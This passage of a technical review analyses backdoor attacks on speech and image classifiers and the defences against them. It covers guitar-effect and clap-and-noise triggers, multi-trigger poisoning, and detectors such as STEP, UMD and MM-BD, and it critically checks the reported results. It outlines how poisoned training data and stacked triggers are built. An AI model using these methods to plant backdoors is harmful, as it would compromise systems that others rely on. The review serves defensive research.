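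Shi and colleagues addressed the timing problem in 2022 with triggers that work at any position in the audio. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes them as sounds of less than a second that imitate birdsong or footsteps, with high success on spoken commands and speaker recognition. *STEP* (2026), a paper on detection by Wang, Chen and colleagues, classes this attack and DriNet, also from 2022, among those in which the attacker controls the training. In DriNet, the attacker trains a trigger generator together with the speech model, much as Salem and colleagues had done for images.

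Several members of Shi's group then worked on a less noticeable trigger. *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram* (Zhang, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes a trigger optimised to work regardless of what the person says or when the trigger starts. The trigger had less than half the power of the background noise. The attack succeeded more than 98.2% of the time with digital files and more than 81.0% of the time in physical tests.

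A data supplier can get a similar effect by placing the trigger at random times in the poisoned recordings, as Li, Zhai and colleagues moved triggers around in images. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) does this with the clicks of pens, keyboards and mice. Each click has its own target speaker, so one model contains many backdoors. The attacker also varies the clicks' volume in training, from about half to twice the energy of the speech, because it is hard to control in a real room.

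*Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) applies the same requirements to large pre-trained audio models. The attacker can only play a sound near the microphone and does not know what the person will say or when. The trigger must therefore work on any recording and at any offset, without drowning out the speech.

### Chains of guitar effects

In *Going in Style*, Koffas, Pajola and colleagues (2022) passed each poisoned recording through the digital effects that guitarists use, a trigger they called JingleBack. They call it dynamic because the same effect changes each recording differently, much as WaNet's single warp did with images.

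Three of the six styles tested chain several effects, which makes them stacked triggers. Thirty listeners judged 250 recordings to check that the words were still recognisable, and they correctly identified 95% of the unaltered ones.

| Effects, in order of use | Words that listeners identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Pitch shift | 71% |
| Distortion | 80% |
| Chorus | 89% |
| Pitch shift, distortion, chorus | 45% |
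| Chorus, distortion, reverb | 86% |
| Gain, high-pass filter, phaser | 86% |

The main experiments used a dataset of short commands in 30 classes, with "yes" as the target label. Koffas and colleagues poisoned up to 1% of the training data. They either changed the labels of the poisoned recordings to "yes" or poisoned only recordings of "yes" and left the labels correct. They trained 432 backdoored models and 12 clean ones. The highest attack success rate was 96%. The F1 score on clean data fell by an average of 0.24 percentage points, and by 4.87 points in the worst model.

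With changed labels, some styles succeeded more than half of the time with only 0.1% of the data poisoned. With correct labels, only two styles were effective: the chain of pitch shift, distortion and chorus, and the chain of gain, filter and phaser. Listeners found the first chain the hardest style to understand, and models without a backdoor misclassified about 70% of the recordings altered with it. Damaged speech may force a network to rely on the trigger, as hard-to-recognise images did in the label-consistent attack. But pitch shift alone caused about as many errors in clean models and was not effective with correct labels.

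Longer chains did not always work better. With correct labels, the single pitch shift outperformed the chain of chorus, distortion and reverb. Koffas and colleagues suggest that the number of effects matters less than how much they change the network's input features. These features are a compressed summary of the frequencies, so shifting the pitch changes them directly. The experiments compared models trained on different chains but did not test whether a model trained on a chain also responds to a single effect from it.

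The two styles that Koffas and colleagues considered most effective also worked on speaker recognition, though unevenly. Their success rates were 89.9% and 99.5% on an easy task with five speakers, but 41.4% and 77.4% on a test with 24 speakers from TIMIT, a collection of recordings of people reading sentences. Koffas and colleagues left defences to future work. *Evil Operation* (2023), which proposes a rival attack, argues that JingleBack changes the sound so much that listeners would easily notice it.

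### DynamicTrigger: a clap and masking noise

Mengara (2024), in *The Art of Deception*, brought the two ideas of this report's title together under the name "dynamic stacking of triggers". The attack, DynamicTrigger, targets classifiers that recognise spoken digits. It adds a hand clap to a recording and then disguises the speaker's voice. The procedure for a poisoned recording is roughly this:

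1. Take a recording of a clap, match its sampling rate to that of the speech and turn down its volume.
2. Compute the spectrogram of the speech and replace one range of frequencies with the clap.
3. Add random noise to the spectrogram to mask the speaker's identity.
4. Turn the spectrogram back into sound and give the recording the target label, "3".

Mengara writes that the amplitude part of the spectrogram stays unchanged, but it is unclear how, because replacing a range of frequencies with a clap or adding noise would normally change the amplitude. A later version of the paper also adds a small neural network and a rounding step to the masking.

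It is also unclear how dynamic the trigger is. The abstract refers to fluctuating sampling rates, but the published algorithm uses a single rate, one clap file, one volume and one range of frequencies. Only the noise clearly differs from one recording to the next. The clap resembles an ordinary fixed trigger, at least in its frequencies. Salem and colleagues' random squares and Nguyen and Tran's input-specific patterns varied much more.

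### Whether one component is enough

Mengara claims that a model trained on the stack will also give the target label when the input has only one of the triggers (any-of activation). The paper reports no test of the clap alone or the noise alone, so the claim has no experimental support.

The training data do not settle the matter either. Every poisoned recording carries both the clap and the noise, so the loss on the poisoned examples is

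Σ ℓ(f(T₂(T₁(x))), 3)

where T₁ adds the clap and T₂ the noise. A network that responds to any clap can make this sum small. So can one that responds only to the noise, or one that needs both. All three would reach a success rate of 100% on the full stack, and only separate tests of the components, like those that Li, He and colleagues ran on stacked image triggers, could distinguish them.

If Mengara's claim is right, it is also a problem for the attacker, because a real clap or a recording with similar background noise could activate the backdoor unintentionally. Tests of the components would show both how flexible the attack is and how easily an owner might discover it by accident.

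OrsonTyphanel93 submitted the code to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks and defences, in *Create AudioDynamicTrigger*. The submission repeats the claim about single triggers, again without testing it. It also states that the attack works if a certain function returns an object of the right type. This check shows that the program runs, but not that a model has learned anything.

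Mengara cites two works for the idea of "trigger stacking". The title of *A Pragmatic Label-Specific Backdoor Attack* refers to backdoors for particular labels. *Stacking-Based Deep Neural Network* uses "stacking" in a different sense, to describe networks built in stacked stages for pattern classification. Judging by their titles, neither work appears to study whether a model trained on combined triggers responds to one of them.

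### Two versions of the results

Mengara published the paper in January 2024 and a revised version in September. Mengara poisoned 5% of the data in the first version and 0.2% in the second. All the figures below are percentages.

| Model | Clean accuracy, January | Clean accuracy, September | Success rate, January (5% poisoned) | Success rate, September (0.2% poisoned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 97.31 | 97.31 | 99.75 | 100 |
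| VGG16 | 99.06 | 99.06 | 99.55 | 100 |
| CNN-LSTM | 96.67 | 96.67 | 99.25 | 100 |
| RNN with attention | 96.06 | 96.06 | 100 | 99.0 |
| CNN-RNN | 94.63 | 94.63 | 99.0 | 100 |
| LSTM | 74.12 | 74.12 | 99.0 | 100 |
| ResNet-34 | – | 76.12 | – | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | – | 78.12 | – | 100 |

The clean accuracies of the six original models are the same to two decimal places, although the poisoning rate fell by a factor of 25 and the stated learning rate rose tenfold. New training runs would be unlikely to match them so exactly. The figures may come from clean models that Mengara trained only once, in which case they do not show whether poisoning reduced the backdoored models' accuracy.

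The dataset has 2,500 recordings, in which five speakers each say every digit 50 times. Mengara used 80% of them for training, or 2,000, so a poisoning rate of 0.2% is four recordings. Even more surprisingly, the attack success rate was higher with these four than with 100 poisoned recordings in five of the six models. In Li, He and colleagues' image experiments, by contrast, the average success rate had fallen steeply when they poisoned less of the data.

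In January, the attack had its highest success rate on the RNN with attention, and in September it had its lowest on the same network. Mengara explained both results by saying that the attack fits the way this network handles time.

Four examples could be enough in principle, because a trigger that differs strongly from anything in clean data is easy to learn, and the recordings in this dataset are short and similar. But the way the data was mixed may be a simpler explanation. Mengara states in both versions that the mixed data was built by joining parts of the original training and test sets. If test recordings were in the training data, the models may have memorised some of them, which would inflate both clean accuracy and the success rate. Training might also have included more than four poisoned recordings. Neither version describes the mixing precisely enough to tell whether either happened.

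Even without this problem, the dataset would be a weak basis for claims about banks' voice authentication, which Mengara presents as the reason for the research. The same five people speak in the training and test recordings, and the classifier only has to tell a few digits apart. Mengara repeated each experiment 15 times but doesn't report how much the results varied between runs.

### The evidence that detectors miss it

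Mengara tested one defence, the toolbox's version of activation clustering, which is called activation defence. Without reclassification, it found the clusters of poisoned recordings but also flagged many clean ones. When a second network was used for reclassification, the defence missed the poisoned recordings. Mengara concludes that DynamicTrigger is stealthy.

A defence that flags the poisoned recordings along with too many clean ones has still found them, and the user could listen to everything it flagged. The paper does not state how many poisoned or clean recordings the defence flagged. The January and September versions describe the outcome in almost the same words, although the defence had a very different task in each. If the poisoned recordings came from other digits, they made up about a third of the recordings labelled "3" in the January version and about 2% in the September version.

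The failure of reclassification could also have to do with the labels. Mengara calls DynamicTrigger a clean-label attack, which would mean that all the poisoned recordings really were threes. Reclassification would then be likely to treat them as clean whatever the trigger was. But the paper's formula replaces the label of every poisoned recording,

xᵢ → τ(xᵢ), yᵢ → target label

where τ adds the trigger, and a diagram of the attack describes the same replacement. Under this formula the attack is not clean-label.

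Mengara also states that the attack includes checks to ensure that people cannot hear the trigger, but reports no listening test. Koffas and colleagues' listeners had shown why such a test matters. Mengara does not test the attack against STRIP, trigger inversion or spectral signatures, so the conclusion's claim that it resists "standard defence methods" rests on a mixed result from one defence.

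### The extension to speech transformers

The September version adds a second attack, TranStyBack, which inserts the clap and then applies effects like those in JingleBack. This makes a longer stack, although the algorithm seems to apply all six styles in turn, while the table lists them as separate triggers. Some of the effects are also much stronger than JingleBack's. Mengara's pitch shift is at least twice as large as the one that cut listeners' accuracy to 71%.

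Mengara adds components in the extension, although it appears under the heading "ablation study". An ablation study normally removes components to see what each contributes, which would have tested the claim about single triggers.

Mengara reports a 100% success rate on six large pre-trained speech transformers, including OpenAI's Whisper, using recordings from TIMIT. The clean accuracies in the table of these results also appear in the January version, but for different models.

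| Clean accuracy | Model in January | Model in September |
|---|---|---|
| 97.63% | CNN, on TIMIT | Whisper |
| 99.06% | VGG16, on TIMIT | MMS |
| 87.81% | CNN-LSTM, on TIMIT | Distil-Whisper |
| 96.06% | RNN with attention, on TIMIT | Wav2Vec2 |
| 87.31% | CNN-RNN, on TIMIT | HuBERT |
| 74.12% | LSTM, on spoken digits | Wav2Vec2-BERT |

Six separate measurements would almost certainly not match six earlier ones to two decimal places. Someone may have mistakenly reused the old table with the names changed. Whatever the cause, the accuracies cannot count as measurements of the transformers, which also casts doubt on the success rates beside them.

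The January figures for TIMIT are hard to reconcile with those in JingleBack. JingleBack's best network reached an F1 score of only 0.57 with 24 speakers, while Mengara's CNN recognised 97.63% of the recordings from a corpus of 630 speakers. Koffas and colleagues had cut every recording to one second, which makes the task harder, but the gap is still very wide. Mengara's paper also doesn't explain how it turned models such as Whisper, which transcribe speech, into classifiers that can output "3".

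Mengara plotted the networks' features to examine the stylistic attack. According to the paper, the plots show how the poisoned recordings deviate from the clean ones. If so, a detector that looks for separate groups might well find the poisoned recordings.

So far, the evidence for DynamicTrigger comes from Mengara's own experiments. Wang and colleagues reproduced seven other audio attacks to test STEP in 2026, but not this one. Because the dataset is small, an independent team could try to replicate the result with four poisoned recordings with little effort.

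### Detecting a trigger by its stability

Like STRIP, STEP (stability-based trigger exposure profiling) checks each recording as it arrives, but it needs only the label the model returns, while STRIP also needs the probabilities. Wang and colleagues start from the idea that changes to a recording affect a trigger differently from speech, and they test this in two opposite ways.

The first test destroys the meaning of the speech by blending, as in STRIP. The program mixes the incoming recording x with a random clean one,

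mixed recording = α·x + (1 − α)·x_random

and counts how often the label changes. It does this five times at each of three mixing strengths. Clean speech should soon lose its label, while a recording with a strong trigger may keep it.

The second test keeps the meaning but changes the sound, with eleven distortions such as noise, room echo, filtering and a different speed. A person would still understand the words, and a good model should still recognize them. Wang and colleagues expect the distortions to break many triggers, so that the label changes back. Together the tests take 26 model queries per recording.

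For each test, the program learns the normal pattern of label changes from clean recordings and gives an incoming recording a score for how unusual its pattern is. It then combines the two scores,

combined score = (1 − β)·s_distortion + β·s_mixing

where β depends on how much each score varies among clean recordings. The steadier score gets more weight. If the mixing score has a quarter of the variance of the other, for example, β is 0.8. The defender sets the threshold from clean recordings too, and so needs no examples of a trigger.

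Wang and colleagues planted seven backdoors in a network that recognises 251 speakers. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector scores a triggered recording higher than a clean one. Guessing would give 50%. The last column gives the equal error rate, which is the detector's error rate at the threshold where it misses the same share of triggered recordings as the share of clean recordings it wrongly flags. All figures are percentages.

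| Attack | Trigger | STRIP, AUROC | STEP, AUROC | STEP, equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SineTone | A steady tone | 99.97 | 99.97 | 0.51 |
| Ultrasonic | An inaudible high tone | 99.97 | 100.00 | 0.06 |
| Natural | An environmental sound | 100.00 | 99.85 | 0.31 |
| PBSM | A raised pitch that hides a short sound | 91.61 | 97.34 | 8.47 |
| JingleBack | An effect on the whole recording | 88.42 | 94.96 | 8.13 |
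| EmoBack | An emotional tone of voice | 76.56 | 97.65 | 6.78 |
| TrojanRoom | The echo of a particular room | 76.23 | 95.67 | 7.53 |
| Average | | 90.39 | 97.92 | 4.54 |

STRIP already detected added sounds almost perfectly but was weak against triggers that change the whole recording. STEP detects those triggers mainly with its distortion test. With the mixing test alone, STEP's AUROC was 99.84% for the steady tone but only 56.61% for the emotional voice and 58.13% for the room echo. With the distortion test alone, it was 89.52% for the tone, 94.37% for the emotional voice and 94.04% for the room echo.

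The result for JingleBack may not apply to Koffas and colleagues' original attack, because Wang and colleagues describe their reproduction as a convolution with a music jingle, not a chain of guitar effects. STEP also had its lowest AUROC on this reproduction. An equal error rate of 8.13% could mean many false alarms in practice. If 100 of 100,000 recordings carried the trigger, the detector would catch about 92 of them and wrongly flag about 8,100 clean ones. A defender could reduce the false alarms with a stricter threshold, but would then miss more triggers.

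Wang and colleagues' explanation for the distortion test is less certain than its results. TeCo, an older detector that also distorts the input, ranked clean recordings as more suspicious than triggered ones in six of the seven attacks. They conclude that TeCo's distortions damaged the speech more than they damaged the triggers, although they expect triggers to be fragile. STEP uses different distortions, so triggers may still be fragile under those. But STEP learns only what is normal, so its scores do not show whether triggered recordings stood out because they were fragile or because they were unusually stable.

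STEP also worked on other models and tasks. Its average AUROC was 98.32% for a different speaker-recognition network and between 91.5% and 97.5% for networks that recognise commands. Wang and colleagues also played 60 triggered recordings through a loudspeaker and recorded each with three phones. STEP detected every one that activated the backdoor. However, all the main attacks had a poisoning rate of 20% and success rates above 95%. Qi and colleagues had found with images that a weakly learned trigger can be harder to detect, so STEP might miss a backdoor more often if the poisoning rate were much lower.

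None of the seven attacks uses the clap-and-noise stack, but STEP's design suggests that it would detect one. If either component activates the backdoor alone, the trigger should survive more changes, making it easier for the mixing test to find. If the backdoor requires both, damage to one component is enough to break the trigger, and the distortion test should detect this. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that if attackers who know of STEP design a trigger to survive distortion, it will tend to dominate when the recording is mixed with others. They have not tested such an attacker.

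### Triggers without an added sound

Other attackers avoid adding a sound that a listener or a filter could pick out. The 2023 attack PhaseBack hides its trigger in the phase of the sound, and *Evil Operation* describes the result as inaudible. According to *You Are the Trigger*, attackers in 2026 also used injected noise and a changed speaking rate as triggers for audio language models, which answer spoken questions. The same source describes a 2024 attack on Whisper in which environmental sounds controlled the length of the transcript. A program that detects speech could weaken that attack, because the trigger was not speech.

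*You Are the Trigger* makes the speaker the trigger, so the attacker does not have to alter the recording when using the backdoor. Such a trigger would vary with every word the person says, and filters would have no added sound to remove. It could also be difficult for STEP to detect, because the recording may behave just like clean speech in both of its tests. Mixing in another voice disturbs the speaker's voice as much as the words, and mild distortion should leave both intact. STEP did detect the emotional voices in EmoBack, but there the attacker had changed the tone of voice artificially.

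## 2024 to 2026: many kinds of trigger in one image classifier

In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024, revised 2025), Li, He and colleagues studied image classifiers that contain up to ten kinds of trigger. Unlike Mengara, they tested the parts of a stacked trigger separately. Earlier attacks had also planted several triggers in one model. For example, *Isolate Trigger* (2025), a paper on detection, describes RobNet, a 2021 attack in which a malicious cloud provider plants different triggers for the same label or for different ones. Li and colleagues mixed triggers of very different kinds and then measured how well existing defences worked against them.

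### Ten triggers in one training set

Their ten triggers were a single pixel, the BadNets pattern, an adversarially altered version of that pattern, the Trojan Attack's optimised patch, a blended picture, a wave pattern, a smooth pattern, a photo filter, WaNet's warp, and the input-aware trigger (which they call "Dynamic"). They planted all ten by altering images and labels, so the network presumably learned the last two without the noise mode and cross-trigger mode that had hidden them from Neural Cleanse.

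In parallel poisoning, the attacker splits the chosen images into ten equal groups and puts a different trigger in each. The training loss becomes

total loss = Σ ℓ(f(x), y) over the clean examples + Σₖ Σ ℓ(f(Tₖ(x)), yₖ) over the examples with trigger k

where Tₖ adds the k-th trigger and yₖ is the label the attacker gives the result. Li and colleagues trained two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process the patches together. The table gives the success rates on CIFAR-10 in per cent, averaged over the ten triggers and four networks.

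| Training data poisoned, all triggers together | All-to-one | All-to-all | All-to-random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.5 | 88.0 | 86.4 |
| 1% | 82.9 | 38.4 | 65.7 |
| 0.5% | 64.0 | 15.4 | 41.2 |
| 0.2% | 33.3 | 3.0 | 23.3 |

Some triggers worked far better than others, which the averages don't show. At the 0.2% poisoning rate, each trigger had ten poisoned images out of 50,000. With all-to-one labels, the input-aware trigger still succeeded 90.3% of the time, while the smooth pattern succeeded 1.8% of the time. With all-to-all labels, no trigger succeeded more than 9% of the time.

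Even with 10% of the data poisoned, the BadNets pattern succeeded only 51.6% of the time under all-to-random labels and its altered version 41.8%, while the other eight triggers averaged 96.3%. If each trigger had its own random target, the network may have had to learn different labels for these two similar patterns. The all-to-random success rates are rough. For individual networks, they vary in steps of about 1.1 percentage points, which suggests that Li and colleagues tested each trigger on only about 90 images.

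Triggers worked about as well when they shared a model as when each had its own. In a separate comparison on ResNet-18 with all-to-one labels, ten triggers in one model had an average success rate of 97.95%, against 97.96% for triggers planted one to a model. Clean accuracy was 92.9% for the shared model and 93.1% for the single-trigger models. The total poisoning rate was 10% in both set-ups, so each trigger in the shared model apparently had a tenth as many poisoned images as a trigger with its own model.

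Li and colleagues also tried five of the triggers on 20 classes of ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger. With 10% of the data poisoned and all-to-one labels, four of the five triggers succeeded at least 85% of the time, while the Trojan patch succeeded 31.3% of the time. With 1% poisoned, the BadNets pattern's success rate fell to 7.8%, but the three triggers that cover the whole image still succeeded 53% to 65% of the time.

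### Overwriting and cross-activation

In sequential poisoning, attackers take turns training the same model, for ten epochs per trigger. The success rate of the single-pixel trigger fell from 91.9% when it was new to 41.0% after the BadNets stage and 2.5% after the Trojan stage. Li and colleagues call this overwriting and found it for almost all the triggers.

Their paper describes the training data inconsistently. In the threat model, the attackers stack their triggers on the same images, but in the method section they poison separate images. Under the method's formula, the earlier poisoned images also stay in the dataset. By the last stage, the data would then closely resemble the parallel dataset, in which the single-pixel trigger succeeded about 94% of the time. The drop in its success rate to 2.5% is easier to explain if the later stages left out the earlier poisoned images, or if new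 triggers covered old ones.

If the later stages did leave out the earlier trigger, overwriting may be ordinary forgetting. Further training on clean data had already weakened Gu and colleagues' road-sign backdoor. Li and colleagues don't report a test in which the model trains for ten more epochs without a new trigger, so it is unclear how much the new triggers contributed.

Some triggers worked before anyone had planted them, an effect called cross-activation. After the BadNets stage, the Trojan patch, the blended picture and the input-aware trigger all had success rates of 100%. The altered BadNets pattern reached 56%, the smooth pattern 45% and the photo filter 38.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that triggers activate one another when their pixels are similar. This may explain the Trojan patch, but a blended picture has little in common with the small BadNets checkerboard. A network that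 has only had to distinguish clean images from one kind of altered image may treat many alterations alike.

These figures depend on how one reads the published results grid. Its caption says that each row is a training stage and each column a test trigger, which gives the reading above. Elsewhere, Li and colleagues describe the same 45% and 100% as BadNets losing its effect and regaining it when they planted the input-aware trigger. That would instead be the revival of an old backdoor.

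### Stacking four triggers

For their third design, hybrid poisoning, Li and colleagues put several triggers on the same image. Starting from the clean image x₀, they blend in one trigger at a time,

xₖ = λ·Tₖ + (1 − λ)·xₖ₋₁

where λ is the weight of the new trigger and the poisoned image is the last xₖ. For a warp or a filter, which has no pattern of its own, Tₖ is presumably the altered image.

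The formula makes early triggers fainter than late ones, so their order should matter. With four patterns and a λ of 0.2, a value chosen here for illustration, the last pattern makes up 20% of the final image, the first about 10% and the original picture 41%. Li and colleagues first write that order has minimal impact on the success rate, but after testing three orders, they conclude that later triggers can weaken earlier ones. They also write that the input-aware trigger does not work well in a stack, but then that it kept a high success rate in every order.

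The stack with a success rate of at least 90% combined the BadNets pattern, the input-aware trigger, the photo filter and the warp, all with one target label. Applied alone, the filter reached 96.7% in the first 20 epochs but settled at 52.9%, and the warp reached 45.8% but settled at 21.4%. The blended picture and the wave pattern, which were not in the stack, also activated the backdoor in the middle of training but not at the end.

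The network apparently learned a loose rule first and a narrower one later. The training data did not require the narrower rule, because no image carried a single trigger with its true label. How many of the stacked triggers the backdoor needs can therefore depend on when training stops. An owner who happened to apply the photo filter to the finished model's input images would still activate the backdoor about half the time.

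### Many triggers or many target labels?

Li and colleagues ran four detectors on models with ten parallel triggers: Neural Cleanse, UMD, MM-BD and a method that makes the network unlearn its ordinary task so that the backdoor stands out. All four did well under all-to-one labels. Their AUROC fell by nearly 50% under all-to-all labels and by about 40% under all-to-random labels, which brings even a good detector close to guessing. The unlearning method was consistently the best.

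The models that defeated the detectors differed from those that didn't in the number of target labels, not the number of triggers. Li and colleagues conclude that multiple triggers defeat the detectors, but the detectors worked on the all-to-one models, which also contained ten triggers. Neural Cleanse's anomaly index, for example, works only if most labels are clean, however many triggers there are.

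A proper test would vary the two numbers separately. The comparison between one and ten triggers covers only attack success and clean accuracy, not detection. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, provide the missing control for Neural Cleanse by planting a single trigger in each CIFAR-10 model and changing only the labels. In the last column, each class had its own randomly assigned target. The figures are the percentage of models each detector judged correctly.

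| Detector | Clean models | One trigger, one target label | One trigger, ten target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 60 | 55 | 30 |
| ABS | 95 (set in advance) | 90 | 20 |
| K-Arm, a later inversion method | 95 (set in advance) | 100 | 45 |
| UMD | 90 | 90 | 95 |

Neural Cleanse was hardly better than guessing on these models even with one target, since it wrongly flagged 40% of the clean ones. The contrast is clearer on German traffic signs, where Neural Cleanse judged 90% of clean models correctly and found 85% of the backdoors with one target, but only 35% when every label was a target. So one trigger is enough to defeat Neural Cleanse if it leads to enough labels.

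### UMD compares pairs of classes

UMD compensates for the shortage of clean labels by examining pairs of classes, each with a source and a target. Ten classes form 90 such pairs. If one trigger makes the classifier mistake each class for one other class, it affects only ten pairs and leaves 80 for comparison.

The method first searches for a small trigger for each pair, using a few clean images. Then it tests whether the trigger it found for one pair also works on another. For pairs a and b, the transferability is

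T(a, b) = share of images from b's source class that a's trigger sends to b's target class

Suppose the attacker's trigger turns cats into dogs and dogs into horses. A trigger recovered from the cat-to-dog pair should then also turn dogs into horses. Clean pairs sometimes have small triggers because some classes are naturally easy to confuse, but those triggers rarely transfer to other pairs. UMD looks for a group of pairs in which each pair's trigger works on the others in the group but not on pairs outside it.

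It always finds some group, so it still has to decide whether the group is suspicious. It calculates

r = (median of 1/size in the group − median of 1/size outside it) / (1.4826 × MAD outside it)

where size is the size of the recovered trigger. Unlike in Neural Cleanse's anomaly index, the MAD comes only from pairs outside the group, so the backdoored pairs do not inflate it. The threshold rises with the number of pairs, since a large collection is more likely to contain an outlier by chance. For 80 pairs it is about 3.2.

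This design assumes that each source class has one target. Xiang and colleagues extended it to search for several groups and tested it on ten models, each with three triggers with their own target labels. UMD detected all ten models and found 28 of the 30 triggers, with two false alarms.

Ten triggers, each with a randomly chosen target, would be much harder. On average they would cover about 6.5 different labels, each reachable from nine classes, so about 59 of the 90 pairs would be backdoored. Most of the pairs outside any one group would therefore also be backdoored. This could explain why UMD failed under Li and colleagues' all-to-random scheme, if each trigger had one target.

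Their all-to-all result is harder to explain. Each of the ten triggers makes the model label every class as the next one, so the triggers share the same ten class pairs, and a trigger recovered for one pair should transfer to the others. UMD found 95% of the backdoors in Xiang and colleagues' own all-to-all test, which used one trigger. The number of triggers may therefore matter, perhaps because UMD's search blends features of several triggers into a pattern that suits only one pair. Different settings could also be responsible. Running UMD on Li and colleagues' all-to-all models with one trigger instead of ten would test whether the number of triggers is responsible.

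### MM-BD looks for overconfidence

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, avoid trigger inversion altogether. Their detector looks for a label about which the model can become unusually confident. It works with the logits, the scores g that the network computes before turning them into probabilities. For each label c it finds

M(c) = max over inputs x of [ g_c(x) − highest other logit ]

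The search starts from random images and needs no clean images. The inputs it finds don't have to look like anything recognizable, so the form of the trigger hardly matters.

A simple linear model shows why a backdoor should raise this number. Suppose the model gives every training example the correct label by a margin of at least τ. A clean image x from class s then satisfies g_s(x) − g_t(x) ≥ τ. If the attacker adds a pattern v and relabels the image t, training also requires g_t(x + v) − g_s(x + v) ≥ τ. In a linear model g(x + v) = g(x) + g(v), so adding the two inequalities gives

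g_t(v) − g_s(v) ≥ 2τ

The pattern has to outweigh the evidence for the true class and then favor the target class by the same margin. Wang, Xiang and colleagues observed the same effect in deep networks, which are not linear.

To decide whether the largest of K values is suspicious, MM-BD fits a distribution H to the other K − 1 and computes

p = 1 − H(largest M)^(K−1)

The detector reports a backdoor if p is below 0.05. On CIFAR-10 it detected between 76.7% and 100% of the backdoors, depending on the trigger and the number of source classes, and correctly classified 86.7% of clean models. It also detected eight of ten input-aware backdoors and all ten WaNet backdoors. An attacker who controls the training can evade it by adding a margin penalty to the loss, but this somewhat reduces accuracy on clean inputs.

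MM-BD did well in Li and colleagues' test with ten triggers and one target label, as this reasoning predicts. But when every label is a target, it has no normal values to fit H to. Wang, Xiang and colleagues had already called unsupervised detection "ill-posed" in this case. They planted ten backdoors in each of ten models, with a separate patch for every pair of classes, and compared the margins with those of ten clean models. For false-alarm rates up to 25%, the area under the detection curve was 0.247, where the maximum is 0.25.

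So the margins could still be used to detect the backdoors when each model had ten triggers and ten targets. Only the comparison within a single model failed, as it had with Neural Cleanse. A defender with some clean models for the same task could use them to set the threshold, but may not need the suspect model if one of the clean ones is good.

### Removing ten backdoors at once

A defender can also try to repair a model without knowing its triggers. Li and colleagues gave five repair methods 500 clean images each:

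- **Fine-tuning** continues training on the clean images.
- **Fine-pruning** first removes neurons that stay quiet on clean images.
- **Neural attention distillation** trains the model to imitate the activations of a fine-tuned copy.
- **Adversarial neuron pruning** removes the neurons whose disturbance most easily causes errors.
- **Anti-Backdoor Model** aims to counter the backdoor without changing the original network, by exploiting interactions between triggers.

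The table gives the average success rate after repair, in per cent, and clean accuracy under all-to-one labels.

| Repair | All-to-one | All-to-all | All-to-random | Clean accuracy, all-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2 | 82.5 | 88.3 | 94.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 79.9 | 70.3 | 86.3 | 91.4 |
| Fine-pruning | 65.1 | 64.3 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Neural attention distillation | 30.8 | 53.5 | 62.9 | 85.5 |
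| Adversarial neuron pruning | 9.7 | 67.5 | 79.1 | 85.3 |
| Anti-Backdoor Model | 23.7 | 49.3 | 68.1 | 89.5 |

Adversarial neuron pruning cut the single-pixel trigger's success rate to 0.00% under all-to-one labels, which contradicts the statement by Li and colleagues that no method fully removed any of the ten triggers. The same method left the wave pattern's rate at 42.9%, so it did not clean the whole model. The figures for the Anti-Backdoor Model under all-to-all labels are also inconsistent. The text gives 58.7% and the table gives 49.3%, but the ten individual rates in the table average 48.7%.

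Pruning sometimes helped the attack. Under all-to-random labels, it raised the success rate of the altered BadNets pattern from 39.4% to 83.6% and that of the original from 55.7% to 65.5%. It would be odd for both rates to be this high if the network could not tell the two patterns apart, so the result weakens the explanation that the patterns were competing for different labels.

As with detection, the number of target labels made a large difference, and there was no comparison with single-trigger models. Earlier repairs had worked on models with many targets. Neural Cleanse repaired a traffic-sign model with triggers for every label, and Wang, Xiang and colleagues repaired their ten-patch models by capping every neuron's activation, which left an average attack success rate of 1.7% and a clean accuracy of 89.3%. But both tests used small patches as triggers. When the defender had 20 clean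 images per class, the activation caps hardly affected a faint chessboard trigger spread over the whole image, so some of Li and colleagues' triggers might survive them.

Li and colleagues also report that combining unlearning with a removal method reduced the attack success rate to at most 3% while keeping clean accuracy above 90%. If this holds for all three label schemes, it largely counters the pessimistic results in the table. However, they call the evaluation preliminary and do not state which label scheme they used or give results for individual triggers.

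### A4O: three weak triggers on one image

Vu, Tran and colleagues (2025) stack triggers for a different purpose in *A4O*. They found that a weaker trigger is harder to detect but less successful, so they set out to combine several weak ones into a trigger that still works. Their main version uses a slight warp, faint noise and a sharpening filter. To keep the network from relying on just one of these, they add correctly labelled images with incomplete or altered triggers.

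| Training image | Label |
|---|---|
| Clean | True label |
| All three triggers | Target label |
| One of the triggers | True label |
| A randomly altered version of one trigger | True label |

The third row, which they call joint mode, pushes the network towards all-of activation, as Qi and colleagues' correctly labelled images did. The fourth row resembles WaNet's noise mode.

With all three triggers present, the attack succeeded at least 99.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, CelebA and TinyImageNet. Vu and colleagues take the results as confirmation that the backdoor needs all the triggers, but a single trigger still worked on about 20% to 40% of images, so here too the dependence is only partial. The main paper gives no success rates for two of the three triggers together, which would show how close the attack comes to requiring all three.

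The A4O paper claims that its attack consistently bypasses current defences, and several results support this. Neural Cleanse gave the models an anomaly index below 2 on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, although it searches for a patch and so is poorly suited to finding a warp and a filter. STRIP measured similar entropy for clean and triggered images, and fine-pruning did not fully remove the backdoor.

MSPC, which checks whether a prediction stays the same as it scales up an image's pixel values, had an AUROC of 0.68 on CIFAR-10 and 0.60 on CelebA, so it was weak but better than guessing. TeCo, the distortion-based detector, scored 0.16 on CIFAR-10, which means it usually ranked triggered images as less suspicious than clean ones. Vu and colleagues count this as a complete success for the attack, but the same detector with its ranking reversed would score 0.84, although a defender would first have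 to know to reverse it.

The repair methods often removed the backdoor. BTI-DBF, which separates the features that matter for ordinary images from the rest, reduced the attack's success rate to 1.8% on CIFAR-10, 9.0% on CelebA and 0.2% on TinyImageNet. But clean accuracy fell from 94.7% to 79.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.9% to 16.1% on TinyImageNet. When a trained generator produced the warp, 48.4% of triggered CelebA images still received the target label.

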